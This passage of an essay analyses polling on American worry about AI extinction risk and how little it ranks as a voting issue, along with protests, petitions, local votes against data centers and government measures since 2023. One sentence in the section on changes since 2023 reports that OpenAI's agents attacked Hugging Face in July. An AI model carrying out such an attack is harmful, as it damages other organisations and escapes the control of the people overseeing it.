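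Voting is one of the few protective actions open to citizens, so people who distrust both parties lose one of their options. Theusch told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". His view is what the third explanation predicts, but he is one man, and the CBS News question doesn't show why people are pessimistic. People have much more reason to put pressure on the government if they think it is able but unwilling to control AI than if they think no government could. A pollster would have to ask about ability and willingness separately to find out which belief is more common.

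The companies fare worse, with only 24 percent telling Quinnipiac in September that they had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies and 45 percent saying they had none. In the CBS News poll from May, 78 percent thought companies were encouraging the use of AI to give themselves more power. But people can distrust executives and still think their warnings are sincere. TRT Haber's *ABD'lilerin çoğu yapay zekanın insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*, a Turkish account of the Politico poll, reports that about half of Americans thought AI executives sincerely believed their technology could destroy humanity, while another 26 percent thought such statements were marketing. Suspicion that the warnings are marketing is therefore common enough to matter, but it can explain only part of the muted response.

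People are also divided on who should take charge of AI. In December 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported that eight in ten voters favoured careful development but agreed little about who should regulate it. When Annenberg asked whether the federal government or the states should lead, a third were unsure. The Future of Life Institute (2025), whose surveys support its campaign, found that one American in five trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety. The rest favoured university researchers, international bodies and nonprofit researchers. To decide how advanced AI develops, people preferred scientific organizations and government regulators over the companies that build it.

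### What polls cannot show

Some people form an opinion only when a pollster asks for one. In Cincinnati in the 1970s, George Bishop and colleagues asked residents about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, and about a third gave an opinion on it. Many people know little about AI. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 19 percent said they knew hardly anything about it, and 70 percent of that group still called themselves concerned. The Rutgers survey found that people know less about AI than they think. When pollsters offer a "don't know" option, many people choose it, including 22 percent of those Public First asked about pausing AI development.

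Some of the gap between stated worry and action may come from counting answers people form on the spot as settled beliefs. A woman who first considers human extinction when an interviewer calls, and says she is somewhat concerned, is unlikely to have written to her senator about it. Pollsters can reduce the problem by asking people to name their worries unprompted, as Turner and colleagues did in Los Angeles, or by interviewing the same people again some months later to see whether their answers have changed.

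People also tend to agree with statements that pollsters put to them. The sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser reported an experiment in which about 60 percent of Americans agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, while 57 percent of a matching sample agreed with the opposite statement. The 70 percent of American voters and 80 percent of Australians who endorsed the extinction statement might therefore include many who would have endorsed its opposite. Politeness toward a live interviewer could add to the effect in telephone polls. But this tendency to agree cannot explain all the poll results. In the online ABC News poll, twice as many people saw a high risk of hacking as of extinction, so they were not simply accepting every alarming idea.

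The last problem is that words such as *likely* and *high risk* have no fixed meaning. Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, asked colleagues what they meant by "a serious possibility" in a report they had all approved, and their answers ranged from a 20 percent chance to an 80 percent chance. Poll respondents are unlikely to agree more closely than they did. One person who tells ABC News that the risk of extinction is high may mean 5 percent, which is high for the end of humanity, and another may mean 60 percent. Some of the 17 percent who chose "almost certainly" in the Politico poll were probably expressing alarm or anger at the companies, rather than a belief that humanity will die out.

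Asking people for a numerical probability would help only a little. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin, who study how people judge risk, found that some people who answer "50 percent" mean they have no idea. A pollster would get a more useful answer by asking for the probability within a stated period, offering "don't know" as a choice, and then asking people to compare their figure with a familiar risk, such as dying in a car crash.

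## How high AI ranks among people's concerns

Between 1 and 56 percent of Americans treat AI as an important issue, depending on how pollsters ask. Pollsters use four kinds of question, which differ mainly in how much respondents have to weigh AI against issues such as rent, health care and immigration.

### Four kinds of question

Every month, Gallup telephones adults and asks, without offering a list of answers, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" According to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, 1 percent gave an answer about the advancement of computers and technology in September 2026, the same share as for the environment, pollution and climate change combined. Thirty percent named the government or poor leadership, 13 percent the cost of living and 10 percent immigration. Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,200 people for its July poll, and 1 percent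 of that sample is 12 people.

Gallup has no category for AI, so it may count a few AI worries under other categories. For example, an answer that robots will take all the jobs could be counted under unemployment. But unemployment drew only 1 percent in September and energy less than half a percent, so neither could include many AI worries.

Poll results depend heavily on how many answers people may give. Gallup's respondents mostly name one problem, and its categories add up to 133 percent. *These are Americans' biggest priorities for the government in 2026* (2025) reports a December 2025 AP-NORC poll that also asked an open question, about problems people wanted the government to work on, but accepted up to five answers. In that poll, 12 percent named the environment and climate, compared with 1 percent in Gallup's. Climate change is evidently the third or fourth worry of many people who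 would not name it first. AI did not make AP-NORC's top ten, in which taxes ranked last at 13 percent.

Few voters choose AI as a top issue, even when a poll lists it as an option. In the poll that Jain reported for The Argument in June 2026, 6 percent of voters put AI among their top two issues. In October, 3 percent of voters told NBC News that the most important issue facing the country was AI data centers, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on. After the November midterm elections, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked what had driven people's votes, and its founder, Brent Buchanan, said that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent" (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). In the Associated Press's election poll, about four in ten voters chose the economy and three in ten chose the state of democracy, which left about three in ten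 for all other issues (PBS News, 2026, *The economy and the state of democracy are voters' top issues*).

In a rating question, people judge each issue separately and can call all of them serious. In April 2026, the Pew Research Center asked 5,103 adults whether each of 13 problems was a very big one for the country. *Americans See Health Care Costs, Deficit, Inflation as Big Problems* (Gracia and Shepard 2026) reports that nearly four in ten said so of climate change. That same month, 1 percent of Gallup's respondents named the environment. Pew's list did not include AI. The closest equivalent is the March Fox News poll, in which two-thirds of voters were extremely or very concerned about AI.

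Exit polls, which survey people as they vote or in the weeks before, can ask them to choose among issues or rate their importance. The 2026 exit poll used both types of question, and AI's highest importance score came from the rating.

| Kind of question | Poll | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Gallup, September 2026 | 1% named computers or technology |
| Most important issue | NBC News, October 2026 | 3% named AI data centers |
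| What drove the vote | Cygnal, after the midterms | 1% chose AI |
| Top two issues | Jain, May–June 2026 | 6% chose AI |
| Rating | Fox News, March 2026 | 66% extremely or very concerned |
| Exit poll rating | NBC News, November 2026 | 23% crucial to their vote, 33% a major factor |

Which of these figures is most useful depends on what one wants to know. A legislator deciding whether AI could lose her the next election should probably look at the lists. The ratings are a better guide to whether voters would object if she regulated AI, and most would not. Cygnal's respondents ranked AI last among their reasons for voting, but when asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, they placed AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.

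Outside the United States the evidence is thinner. Between March and October 2025, Gallup asked about 1,000 people in each of 107 countries an open question about national problems, according to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026). In Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026), the leading answers are the economy, work, governance and safety. Americans put politics first, as people in only eight other countries did, but they do not seem unusual in ranking technology low.

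### What the exit poll measured

The figures of 23 and 33 percent come from an NBC News exit poll and add up to a majority, which makes them the best evidence that AI has become an important political issue. However, reports differ on what the question was about. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* gives the subject as data centers, CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) gives it as "AI data centers", and Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* gives it as "AI and data centers". If the question covered both AI and data centers, a voter whose electricity bill had doubled and a voter who feared extinction could both have answered "crucial", and the results would not distinguish them.

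The first kind of voter was probably far more common. In an Annenberg poll early in 2026, 49 percent opposed data centers, and by the summer opposition had reached 61 percent, according to PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*. Local critics complained of noise, falling property values and the water and power the buildings use. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) says voters mainly worry about electricity prices, so it treats anger over data centers as part of wider anger about the cost of living.

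Feelings about AI play some part in opposition to data centers. CBS News found that voters who thought AI did more harm than good tended to oppose a data center in their community, while those who thought it would help society were more open to one. Participants in Buchanan's focus groups called the buildings "soulless" and wondered whether they would be used for surveillance. Data centers are one of the few visible parts of AI, so they may attract complaints that have little to do with electricity. But the complaints in these accounts are about jobs, bills, privacy and corporate power, not AI wiping out humanity.

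The 56 percent is also small compared with the other ratings. Roughly nine in ten voters called government corruption a major factor in their vote, about the same share as for the cost of living, according to the full exit poll results from CBS News (2026). In a separate CBS News analysis, majorities of young voters, Latinos and women called the cost of living crucial, while fewer than one in four voters said the same of AI and data centers.

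Several newsrooms published similar numbers, but they may not be independent. The polling firm SSRS interviewed tens of thousands of voters for several outlets at once, according to NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026). CBS News's report that data centers were a major factor for "over half of voters" may well rest on the same interviews as NBC's numbers.

Voters sided against the data center industry in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures. But Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't, according to Reason, which suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centers and left Democrats little to campaign on. Both findings could be right, because an issue can matter to voters without helping them choose between candidates who agree about it.

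### Voters who expect extinction and rank other issues higher

The Argument's poll measures the gap most directly, because the same voters answered questions about extinction and about their priorities. Twenty-seven percent said AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 6 percent put AI among their top two issues. Twenty-five percent of the whole sample thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two.

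These three numbers are enough to calculate the rest. The figures in brackets are the values expected if the two answers were unrelated.

| | AI in top two | AI not in top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction likely | 2% (1.6%) | 25% (25.4%) | 27% |
| Everyone else | 4% (4.4%) | 69% (68.6%) | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

In the poll, 27 percent of voters thought AI would probably end humanity. About 7 percent of them (2 out of 27) ranked AI among their top two priorities, compared with about 5 percent of everyone else (4 out of 73). On these figures, people who expect extinction are barely more likely than others to call AI a priority. About 25 percent of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. That is the share we would expect if the two answers were unrelated, since 94 percent of all voters left AI out.

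The calculation is imprecise because it subtracts one rounded number from another. The 27 percent could be anything from 26.5 to 27.5, and the 25 percent anything from 24.5 to 25.5. The overlap between the two groups is therefore between 1 and 3 percent of voters, which means that between about 4 and 11 percent of those who thought extinction likely ranked AI highly. They could have been anywhere from a little over half as likely to more than twice as likely as other voters to do so. Sampling error widens the range a little further, and only the full crosstabs could narrow it.

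The larger result holds despite the rounding, because even at the top of the range, nearly nine in ten voters who thought extinction likely did not rank AI among their top two issues.

The poll's title goes too far in saying that these voters "don't care", since a voter with a sick child and an unpaid mortgage may care about AI and still rank it third. The extinction question, as Jain reports it, also gave no date, and a person who expects extinction in 200 years can sensibly worry about inflation first. Turner and colleagues found a similar gap between fear and priorities over earthquakes in Los Angeles, so the gap in the AI poll does not need an explanation specific to AI.

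Still, if voters who already expect extinction rank AI about as low as everyone else does, convincing more people of the danger might do little to make AI a political priority. A single poll cannot show how people's priorities would change if they became convinced, but this one gives no evidence that they would rank AI higher.

### Changes since 2023

Few pollsters have asked the same question about AI's importance for more than a year or two. Gallup has the longest record, and its results have barely changed. In its April 2024 tables (Gallup, 2024), the share of Americans naming computers and technology never exceeded 1 percent in any month listed, and in some months nobody named them. According to Gallup's May 2026 tables, the share was 1 percent in December 2025 and alternated between 1 percent and less than half a percent in 2026. Users of the prediction site Metaculus had estimated that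 about 1.15 percent of Americans would name the issue by the end of 2025.

These numbers could miss a real increase in concern about AI. Gallup rounds to whole percentages, so a doubling from 0.6 to 1.2 percent would not show. The question also mainly records people's first worry, so it would miss an issue that climbs from thirtieth place to tenth.

Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports on polling by Blue Rose Research, a firm founded by the Democratic data analyst David Shor. Before the midterms, AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues but had risen in importance more than any other over the past year, overtaking guns, climate change, child care, gas prices and abortion. The concerns the poll measured were about work, and nearly four in five people were worried that the government had no plan to protect workers who lose their jobs to AI.

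Pew's list gives no trend for AI. Reason argues that the 3 percent who named data centers in NBC's October poll represent a rise, since nobody would have named them in 2024. That is probably true, but there is no 2024 poll to confirm it. Overall, the evidence suggests that AI has moved from being absent from the list of concerns to its lower middle, mostly because of jobs and electricity.

Concern about other issues has risen much faster. In February 2026, less than half a percent of Gallup's respondents named war in the Middle East. After the United States went to war with Iran, the share rose to 5 percent in March and 8 percent in April. The share naming immigration doubled from 10 to 20 percent between January and February. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and the share naming computers and technology went from under half a percent that month to 1 percent in August. That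 1 percent is about a dozen people, too few to tell whether the share rose.

Jain draws a similar comparison with abortion. Polls before 2022 showed that ending the constitutional right to abortion would be unpopular, but not how badly Republicans would suffer once the Supreme Court ended it. He thinks opinion on AI could collapse as quickly after a visible harm. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis would change how important AI is to voters. Their poll gives a hint of this, as voters opposed banning automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI.

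Senior congressional staff recognize that AI ranks low among voters' concerns. In April 2026, Punchbowl News asked them which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterms. Inflation was on 93 percent of the lists and AI or data centers on 6 percent, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026). The staff underestimated data centers, which became a campaign issue within months, but they were about right about AI's place among voters' top issues. An official who relies on their estimate has little electoral reason to act quickly on AI.

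### Is worry finite?

One popular account of why serious dangers rank low is that people can only worry about so much. In 1991 the psychologists Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer found that most people would rather get two pieces of bad news on different days than on the same day. Linville and Fischer proposed that coping with a loss uses up a limited resource that takes time to recover. In 2006 Elke Weber, who studies decisions about environmental risk, applied the idea to global warming and wrote of a *finite pool of worry*, in which other worries have to shrink when one grows. She cited farmers in Argentina whose concern about one kind of risk fell as their concern about another rose.

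If Weber is right, AI may rank low because inflation has taken up people's capacity for worry, and it should rise when prices settle. The strongest support comes from research on concern about climate change in the years after the 2008 financial crisis. The economists Matthew Kahn and Matthew Kotchen found that when unemployment rose in an American state, people there searched Google less for global warming and more for unemployment.

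The evidence against the idea that new worries displace old ones is better than the evidence for it, at least for worry itself. Matthew Sisco, Weber and other colleagues tested the idea directly during the COVID-19 pandemic. People who became more worried about the virus did not become less worried about climate change, although they and the news media discussed the climate less. Similarly, in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, participants who read about AI extinction stayed just as concerned about AI's present harms.

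Pew's ratings are a useful check on whether each person has a fixed amount of worry, because respondents can rate every problem as very big. Between February 2025 and April 2026, the share who gave that answer rose by 6 points for health care costs, 7 for the federal deficit and 11 for unemployment, and fell by 10 for illegal immigration. The rises and the fall came mostly from different people. Republicans accounted for most of the fall on immigration, while Democrats drove the increases on the deficit and unemployment. People's worries seem to have shifted with which party held the White House. If each person's worry were fixed, Democrats should have become less worried about other problems.

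Attention seems more likely than worry to be the limited resource, and polls that make people choose measure attention. An open question that takes one answer forces a trade-off, because someone who names inflation can't also name AI. A person could be as worried about AI as she was last year but drop out of Gallup's figures for AI because she named rising petrol prices instead.

Attention alone cannot explain why AI ranks low among people's concerns. In June 2026 the consultancy Narrative Strategies (2026) asked 1,033 registered voters what they had recently seen, read or heard about, and 48 percent had heard a lot about AI, compared with 36 percent for health care costs. The sample was not random, so the exact figures are not very reliable, but AI clearly does not lack publicity. Health care still ranks far above it as a concern. One likely reason is that health care costs reach people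 as bills, while most of what they hear about AI is presumably about chatbots, share prices and jobs, which gives them no particular reason to think about extinction. Gallup similarly found across its 107 countries that people's daily experience shaped what they called the main national problem more than outside indicators did.

Climate change has had the same difficulty for longer. Scientists agree about it far more than they do about AI, and people and governments have well-known ways to act on it, yet 1 percent of respondents name it in Gallup's poll. Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 2,000 Registered Voters* (2026), which also used an open question, found the same share. Low salience alone therefore doesn't show that the public doubts the AI warnings or sees no remedy, because an issue with stronger evidence and clearer remedies ranks just as low.

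Climate change has an advantage over AI because many of the voters worried about it belong to one party, whose politicians have to answer to them. In Pew's poll, 63 percent of Democrats called climate change a very big problem, against 14 percent of Republicans. Worry about AI is spread across both parties, which makes a bipartisan law easier to imagine but gives neither party much reason to make AI its cause.

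## What people have done about AI

Since 2023 a few hundred people at a time have marched over the danger of AI catastrophe, and more than a hundred thousand have signed a petition about it. Far more Americans voted in town ballots on data centers in November 2026, though they may or may not have been responding to the extinction warnings.

### Protests and petitions over catastrophic risk

Two groups organize many of the street protests. PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, wants a worldwide halt to the training of more powerful models and keeps to lawful demonstrations. Stop AI, in San Francisco, wants a permanent ban, and police have arrested members for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. In September 2025 one of its activists, Guido Reichstadter, went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices.

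Protests against AI have drawn small crowds. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* describes two London marches in 2026, one of which went from OpenAI's offices to Google's and Meta's. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, covered a protest outside the annual conference of the software company Salesforce.

| Act | Number | Who counted |
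|---|---|---|
| London march, February 2026 | More than 300 people | Unknown; the figure is from Yeni Şafak |
| San Francisco rally, 17 September 2026 | About two dozen people | Torrez, a television reporter |
| London march, November 2026 | Hundreds of people | Unknown; the figure is from Yeni Şafak |
| Pause letter, from March 2023 | 31,810 signatures | The Future of Life Institute, which runs the petition |
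| Statement on Superintelligence, from October 2025 | More than 134,000 signatures | The Future of Life Institute |

Crowd figures are rough, and 300 people is about one in every 30,000 Londoners. Few people join marches on any issue, so small crowds alone are weak evidence of how many people share the marchers' fears. The marchers' motive is unusually clear, since all three people quoted by name in Yeni Şafak spoke of AI ending or endangering humanity.

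The September 2026 warnings led some people to protest. Campaigners gathered outside Downing Street after Hubinger published his estimate of the risk, according to International Business Times UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026). PauseAI also held a rally in Berlin, one of the first of its kind in Germany. Walsroder Zeitung's *PauseAI* (2026) profiles Benjamin Schmidt, who gave up a doctorate in bioinformatics to campaign. According to its German subtitle, the article explains why worry about AI leads so few people to protest.

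Ten or twelve years earlier, as a computer science student, Schmidt had thought a superintelligence was possible but at least 50 years away. He assumed that nobody would be foolish enough to build a computer they could not control, and that if somebody did, other people would deal with it. Lindell and Perry describe the same reliance on others among householders who left earthquake preparation to the federal government. Schmidt changed his mind about two years ago, after looking into AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A system in his own field, rather than anybody's warning, seems to have persuaded him, though he is only one person.

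The Statement on Superintelligence has gathered very few signatures compared with the audience for Coxon's posts. A local campaign gathered many more in proportion to population. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*, a page of an online encyclopedia of American elections, reports that opponents of a data center zone in Frederick County, Maryland, submitted 24,053 signatures in March 2026. The county's Board of Elections accepted 21,029, about one for every 13 residents. The same rate nationwide would have given the Statement on Superintelligence about 25 million signatures.

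The Frederick campaign needed 15,611 valid signatures by 20 March, which could force a public vote on the county's plan. People who sign the superintelligence statement don't know how many signatures would be enough, or what would happen if it got them.

Letters and calls to legislators are harder to count, because each office keeps its own tally and few publish it. Donations and memberships are also hard to add up, since campaign groups choose which figures to announce. Election spending is easier to track, but some of the best-funded committees in 2026 supported faster AI development. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that such groups struggled to turn their money into victories.

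### Worried people who use AI

The number of people using AI has grown every year since the warnings began. In Pew's surveys, 18 percent of American adults had used ChatGPT by mid-2023 and 34 percent by early 2025. Over the same period, concern about AI held roughly steady.

Many people who use AI also worry about it. In June and July 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,320 US citizens how often they had used AI in the past month and how they expected it to affect the country over ten years (*Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*).

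| AI use in the past month | Share of adults | Expect a negative effect on the country |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 21% | 54% |
| Light | About 45% | 40% |
| Many times or almost every day | 34% | 29% |
| Everyone | 100% | 39% |

The 45 percent is the remainder after subtracting the other two groups, and it is consistent with the overall 39 percent, which is the average of the three groups weighted by size. By calculation from the table, about seven in ten of the people who expected AI to harm the country had used it in the past month, and a quarter of them had used it heavily. Some of that use was probably hard to avoid, since the survey asked about "using or interacting with" AI.

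Worrying about AI while continuing to use it is mostly not a contradiction. A smoker who fears lung cancer raises her own risk by continuing to smoke, but a worried person who uses a chatbot to write a cover letter does not make her own death in an AI catastrophe measurably more likely, and giving it up would not protect her. The largest US technology companies have set aside $725 billion for capital spending in 2026, according to Fortune's *data center opposition goes national despite only 8 percent living near one* (2026). Covering that would take about three billion subscribers paying $20 a month. Her employer may also expect her to use AI.

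Continued use of chatbots is weak evidence against sincere worry about extinction. People vote even though a single vote rarely changes an election, and someone who believes that AI companies are gambling with her children's lives might likewise refuse to pay them on principle. A large boycott might also frighten investors. But a boycott needs people to see one another joining it, and people can't see whether their neighbors have stopped using chatbots.

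Using AI may also make people worry less about it. In Annenberg's survey, heavy users were less negative about AI than non-users, even after the researchers controlled for party, age, education, income and other traits. Having heard a lot about AI made no such difference. Perhaps familiarity reassures people, or people who like AI use it more. If familiarity is the cause, normalcy bias could easily set in, because every harmless session with a chatbot feels like evidence of safety, although Coxon and Hubinger said they feared the chatbot's successors.

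### The votes against data centers

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local contests about data centers. The side against data centers won 40 of them, according to Ballotpedia's count, cited in *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026).

| Result | Contests | What voters decided |
|---|---|---|
| Limits approved | 5 | Full bans |
| | 12 | Partial bans, such as bans on large data centers only |
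| | 3 | Six-month moratoriums |
| | 5 | Zoning rules, voter approval for big projects, financial guarantees |
| | 2 | Non-binding statements of opposition |
| Pro-development measures defeated | 5 | Permission to build on particular land |
| | 1 | Terms for a village's talks with a developer |
| | 7 | Non-binding statements of support |

Voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 cases, approving 27 limits and defeating 13 measures that would have helped or endorsed data centers. Some accounts wrongly say that voters approved restrictions in all 40. Nine of the 40 results are not binding, and four came from Wilmington, Ohio, where residents were fighting a single proposed $6 billion project. In the remaining case, voters in Harwood, North Dakota, rejected a review requirement for certain developments, including data centers.

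Voters rejected data centers by wide margins. Across all the measures, 77 percent voted against them, according to Mahoney's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, a news report reposted by HeadTopics, gives unofficial Ohio results ranging from 65 percent for restrictions in Defiance to 82 percent in Granville.

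These towns were not typical, however, because more than half of the measures, by Mahoney's account, began as citizens' initiatives, which required opponents organized enough to get them on the ballot. Other campaigns failed to qualify. In Marana, Arizona, the town clerk rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the land. Supporters in Joplin, Missouri, collected little more than half of the 5,000 signatures they needed, and a statewide proposal in Ohio, which required 413,487, also failed. Still, the winning towns were not far out of line with national opinion. In late August, nearly two-thirds of Americans opposed a data center in their community, according to YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026).

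### Why people opposed data centers

Secret ballots don't record why people voted as they did, so the evidence on motive comes from surveys and public meetings. Survey researchers report in an article from The Conversation, republished by Talking Points Memo, that they asked 1,000 American adults in August 2026 about data centers in their communities. Sixty-five percent were opposed, and the researchers asked them to explain why in their own words. Twenty-eight percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life, 10 percent utility costs, and 13 percent a broad distrust of AI and the AI industry.

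These may be percentages of everyone or only of opponents. They add up to 66, almost exactly the share opposed, so they probably refer to everyone, with each opponent counted under one reason. In that case, about one in five opponents objected because they distrust AI. Otherwise, about one in eight did. One person in this group, whom the researchers give as an example, wants AI better regulated and proven safe before anyone deploys it on a massive scale. That concern is about the technology rather than water, but it falls short of a worry about extinction.

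Gallup found much the same earlier in the year. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that in March, 71 percent opposed a local AI data center, while 53 percent opposed a local nuclear power plant. When Gallup asked for reasons in April, half of the opponents mentioned the use of resources such as water and energy, and about a fifth each mentioned quality of life and economic costs. Most of the remaining reasons were concerns about AI itself.

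People who spoke at public meetings gave similar reasons. Prophecy Gov, an AI startup in San Francisco, collected 10,202 public comments from 906 local government meetings. TechRadar's *Data center developers face mounting resistance in the U.S.* reports that 90.5 percent opposed data centers, that water was the leading concern, and that only 21 percent mentioned AI. The last figure could understate or overstate concern about AI. Local boards decide on land, water and noise, so a speaker who fears AI but wants to win has good reason to raise those issues instead. Some of the 21 percent may have mentioned AI only to say what the building was for. The comments also average about 11 per meeting, so they leave out nearly all residents.

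The Annenberg survey is a better test because it measured opinions of both AI and data centers on two occasions. Opposition to local data centers rose 12 points between the spring and summer of 2026. The share expecting AI to harm the country fell three points, a change too small to distinguish from chance, and demand for regulation stayed the same. If growing fear of AI had driven the opposition, opinion of AI should have worsened too.

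Opposition to local data centers also hardly varied with AI use. Sixty percent of heavy users opposed one, as did 64 percent of people who had not used AI in the past month, although heavy users were far less pessimistic about AI's effect on the country. If anxiety about AI were driving the opposition, the gap would have been larger.

The survey ended on 19 July, seven weeks before Coxon resigned, so it cannot show whether the September warnings won further votes. But most of the opposition predated those warnings, and campaigners in several of these towns were collecting signatures the previous winter. Truthout, which favours the restrictions, reported in *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser* (2026) that more than 500 jurisdictions had adopted bans or moratoriums before election day.

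#### The case that wider anxiety mattered

CBS News found that people with a negative view of AI were more likely to oppose a local data center, but this could be because people who distrust big companies dislike both.

People probably oppose data centers for reasons beyond noise and water use, because those who live nearby don't seem to object more than others. Only 8 percent of opponents live near a data center, according to the advisory firm's report that Fortune covered. Pew Research Center's *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers* (2026) found that 42 percent of the public lives within five miles of an existing or planned one. The two sources may define "near" differently, and many people may not know they live near one. But Pew also found that people who live near a data center and people who don't have similar views of it. In the YouGov poll, 51 percent called new data centers bad for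 the country, and 20 percent called them good.

Opinion also soured on everything at once. Between January and August 2026, the share of adults telling Pew that data centers were mostly bad rose for all five things it asked about:

| Data centers are mostly bad for | January 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The environment | 39% | 54% |
| Home energy costs | 38% | 50% |
| Quality of life nearby | 30% | 49% |
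| Local jobs | 15% | 24% |
| Local tax revenue | 12% | 21% |

People who had only read about water use would have had little reason to change their minds about tax revenue. A general dislike, which could include dislike of AI companies, seems to have affected people's answers to every question.

Electricity bills explain some of this without any fear of AI, because a power grid can spread a data center's costs well beyond the town it is in. In March, most Americans told Pew that their home energy costs had risen in recent years. Of those, about two-thirds blamed data centers at least in part, and 85 percent blamed utility companies wanting to make more money.

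Distrust of AI probably added votes and might have decided a close contest, but with 77 percent of voters on one side, the result seldom depended on it. These surveys don't link the votes to the extinction warnings in particular. To find such a link, a survey would have to ask the same people about both. Election returns also provide no information about people who did not vote, so a resident who fears an AI catastrophe but saw no point in a zoning measure can't be distinguished from one who had never heard of it.

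### What disaster research would expect

Mileti and Sorensen's research suggests that people would act against data centers sooner than against an AI catastrophe. The hazard was easy to picture. One project reportedly used 29 million gallons of water in May 2026, and nearby residents noticed their water pressure drop, the kind of physical sign that makes people take a warning seriously. People could also find the site on a zoning map and act on a specific date, election day.

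Voting against a data center was also about as easy as a protective action can be. Most people who voted on the measures had presumably come to vote for a governor or a member of Congress anyway, so it took them only a few more seconds. They had reason to think it would work, because local governments control land use and local opposition had already stopped or slowed other projects. Data Center Watch, a tracking group cited by Fortune, reports that such opposition delayed or blocked at least 75 projects in the first quarter of 2026. Bigsby and Albarracín found that this kind of evidence makes a frightening message more effective.

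People could also see their neighbors carrying petitions from door to door and filling council meetings. At 73 percent of the meetings that Prophecy Gov examined, nobody spoke in favour. Jamil Davis of Black Voters Matter, who knocked on doors in northern Florida before the election, told Mahoney that people raised utility bills and data centers almost every time. Wood and colleagues believe that seeing others prepare prompts people to prepare, and residents of these towns had many such examples around them.

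The contrast with AI catastrophe does not cleanly test whether people act once they have something to do, because the danger differed as well as the action. Frederick County residents had a more effective way to act than the signers of the superintelligence statement, but they also faced a more certain and closer harm. The time needed to act differed too, since a vote takes seconds and a march through London takes most of a Saturday. A cleaner test would offer the same easy vote on a measure meant to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

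The data center measures were a poor tool for slowing AI. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*, which advises developers, notes that many apply only above a threshold such as 25 megawatts of power demand, or only for 180 days. The threshold does cover the largest facilities, which people worried about AI would most want to stop. But a company that loses in one county can build in another, and the article predicts that demand will stay strong and existing data centers will become more valuable. A ban can fully protect a town's wells while barely slowing AI development. Many bans together might slow it more. The 75 delayed or blocked projects were worth $130 billion, though the delayed ones may still be built.

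Some campaigners against AI catastrophe have appealed to local government. Mediafax's *„Extincția este pe masă”*, a Romanian account of a Euronews report, describes dozens of people marching in San Francisco from OpenAI's offices to Anthropic's and then to City Hall. They wanted a global treaty, asked the companies' staff to quit, and urged Mayor Daniel Lurie and the city's supervisors to declare a local state of emergency over AI. Some also worried about data centers' energy use.

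## What governments have done since 2023

Since 2023, governments have mostly signed declarations, collected promises from companies and set up institutes to test AI models. The European Union and a few American states have passed binding laws that cover catastrophic risk, but the US Congress, which could regulate most of the leading companies, has not.

### The record from 2023 to 2026

In the table, a measure is binding if a government can penalize a company that ignores it. Catastrophic risk means the risk of mass deaths or of humans losing control of AI, not harms such as biased hiring software.

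| Date | Measure | Kind | Does it address catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | Promises by seven AI companies to the White House | Voluntary commitment | Partly: testing for biological and cyber dangers |
| 30 October 2023 | US Executive Order 14110 | Binding order | Yes: companies report on their largest models |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Statement | Yes, but it creates no duties |
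| November 2023 | UK AI Safety Institute | New institution | Yes: staff test models for it |
| May 2024 | Seoul promises by 16 companies | Voluntary commitment | Yes: companies choose their own limits |
| 29 September 2024 | Veto of California's SB 1047 | Reversal | Yes: it was the bill's main subject |
| 20 January 2025 | Revocation of Executive Order 14110 | Reversal | Yes: it ended the duty to report |
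| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris summit statement | Statement | Barely |
| 29 September 2025 | California's SB 53 | Binding law | Yes |
| December 2025 | New York's RAISE Act | Binding law | Yes |
| 2026 | Illinois's SB 315 | Binding law | Yes |
| July 2026 | EU delay of duties for high-risk uses | Reversal | No |
| August 2026 | EU enforcement powers over general-purpose models | Binding law | Yes, for the largest models |
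| 25 September 2026 | US–China incident channel and dialogue | Statement and new channel | Partly |
| 29 September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary commitment | Partly: cyber, biological and chemical threats |

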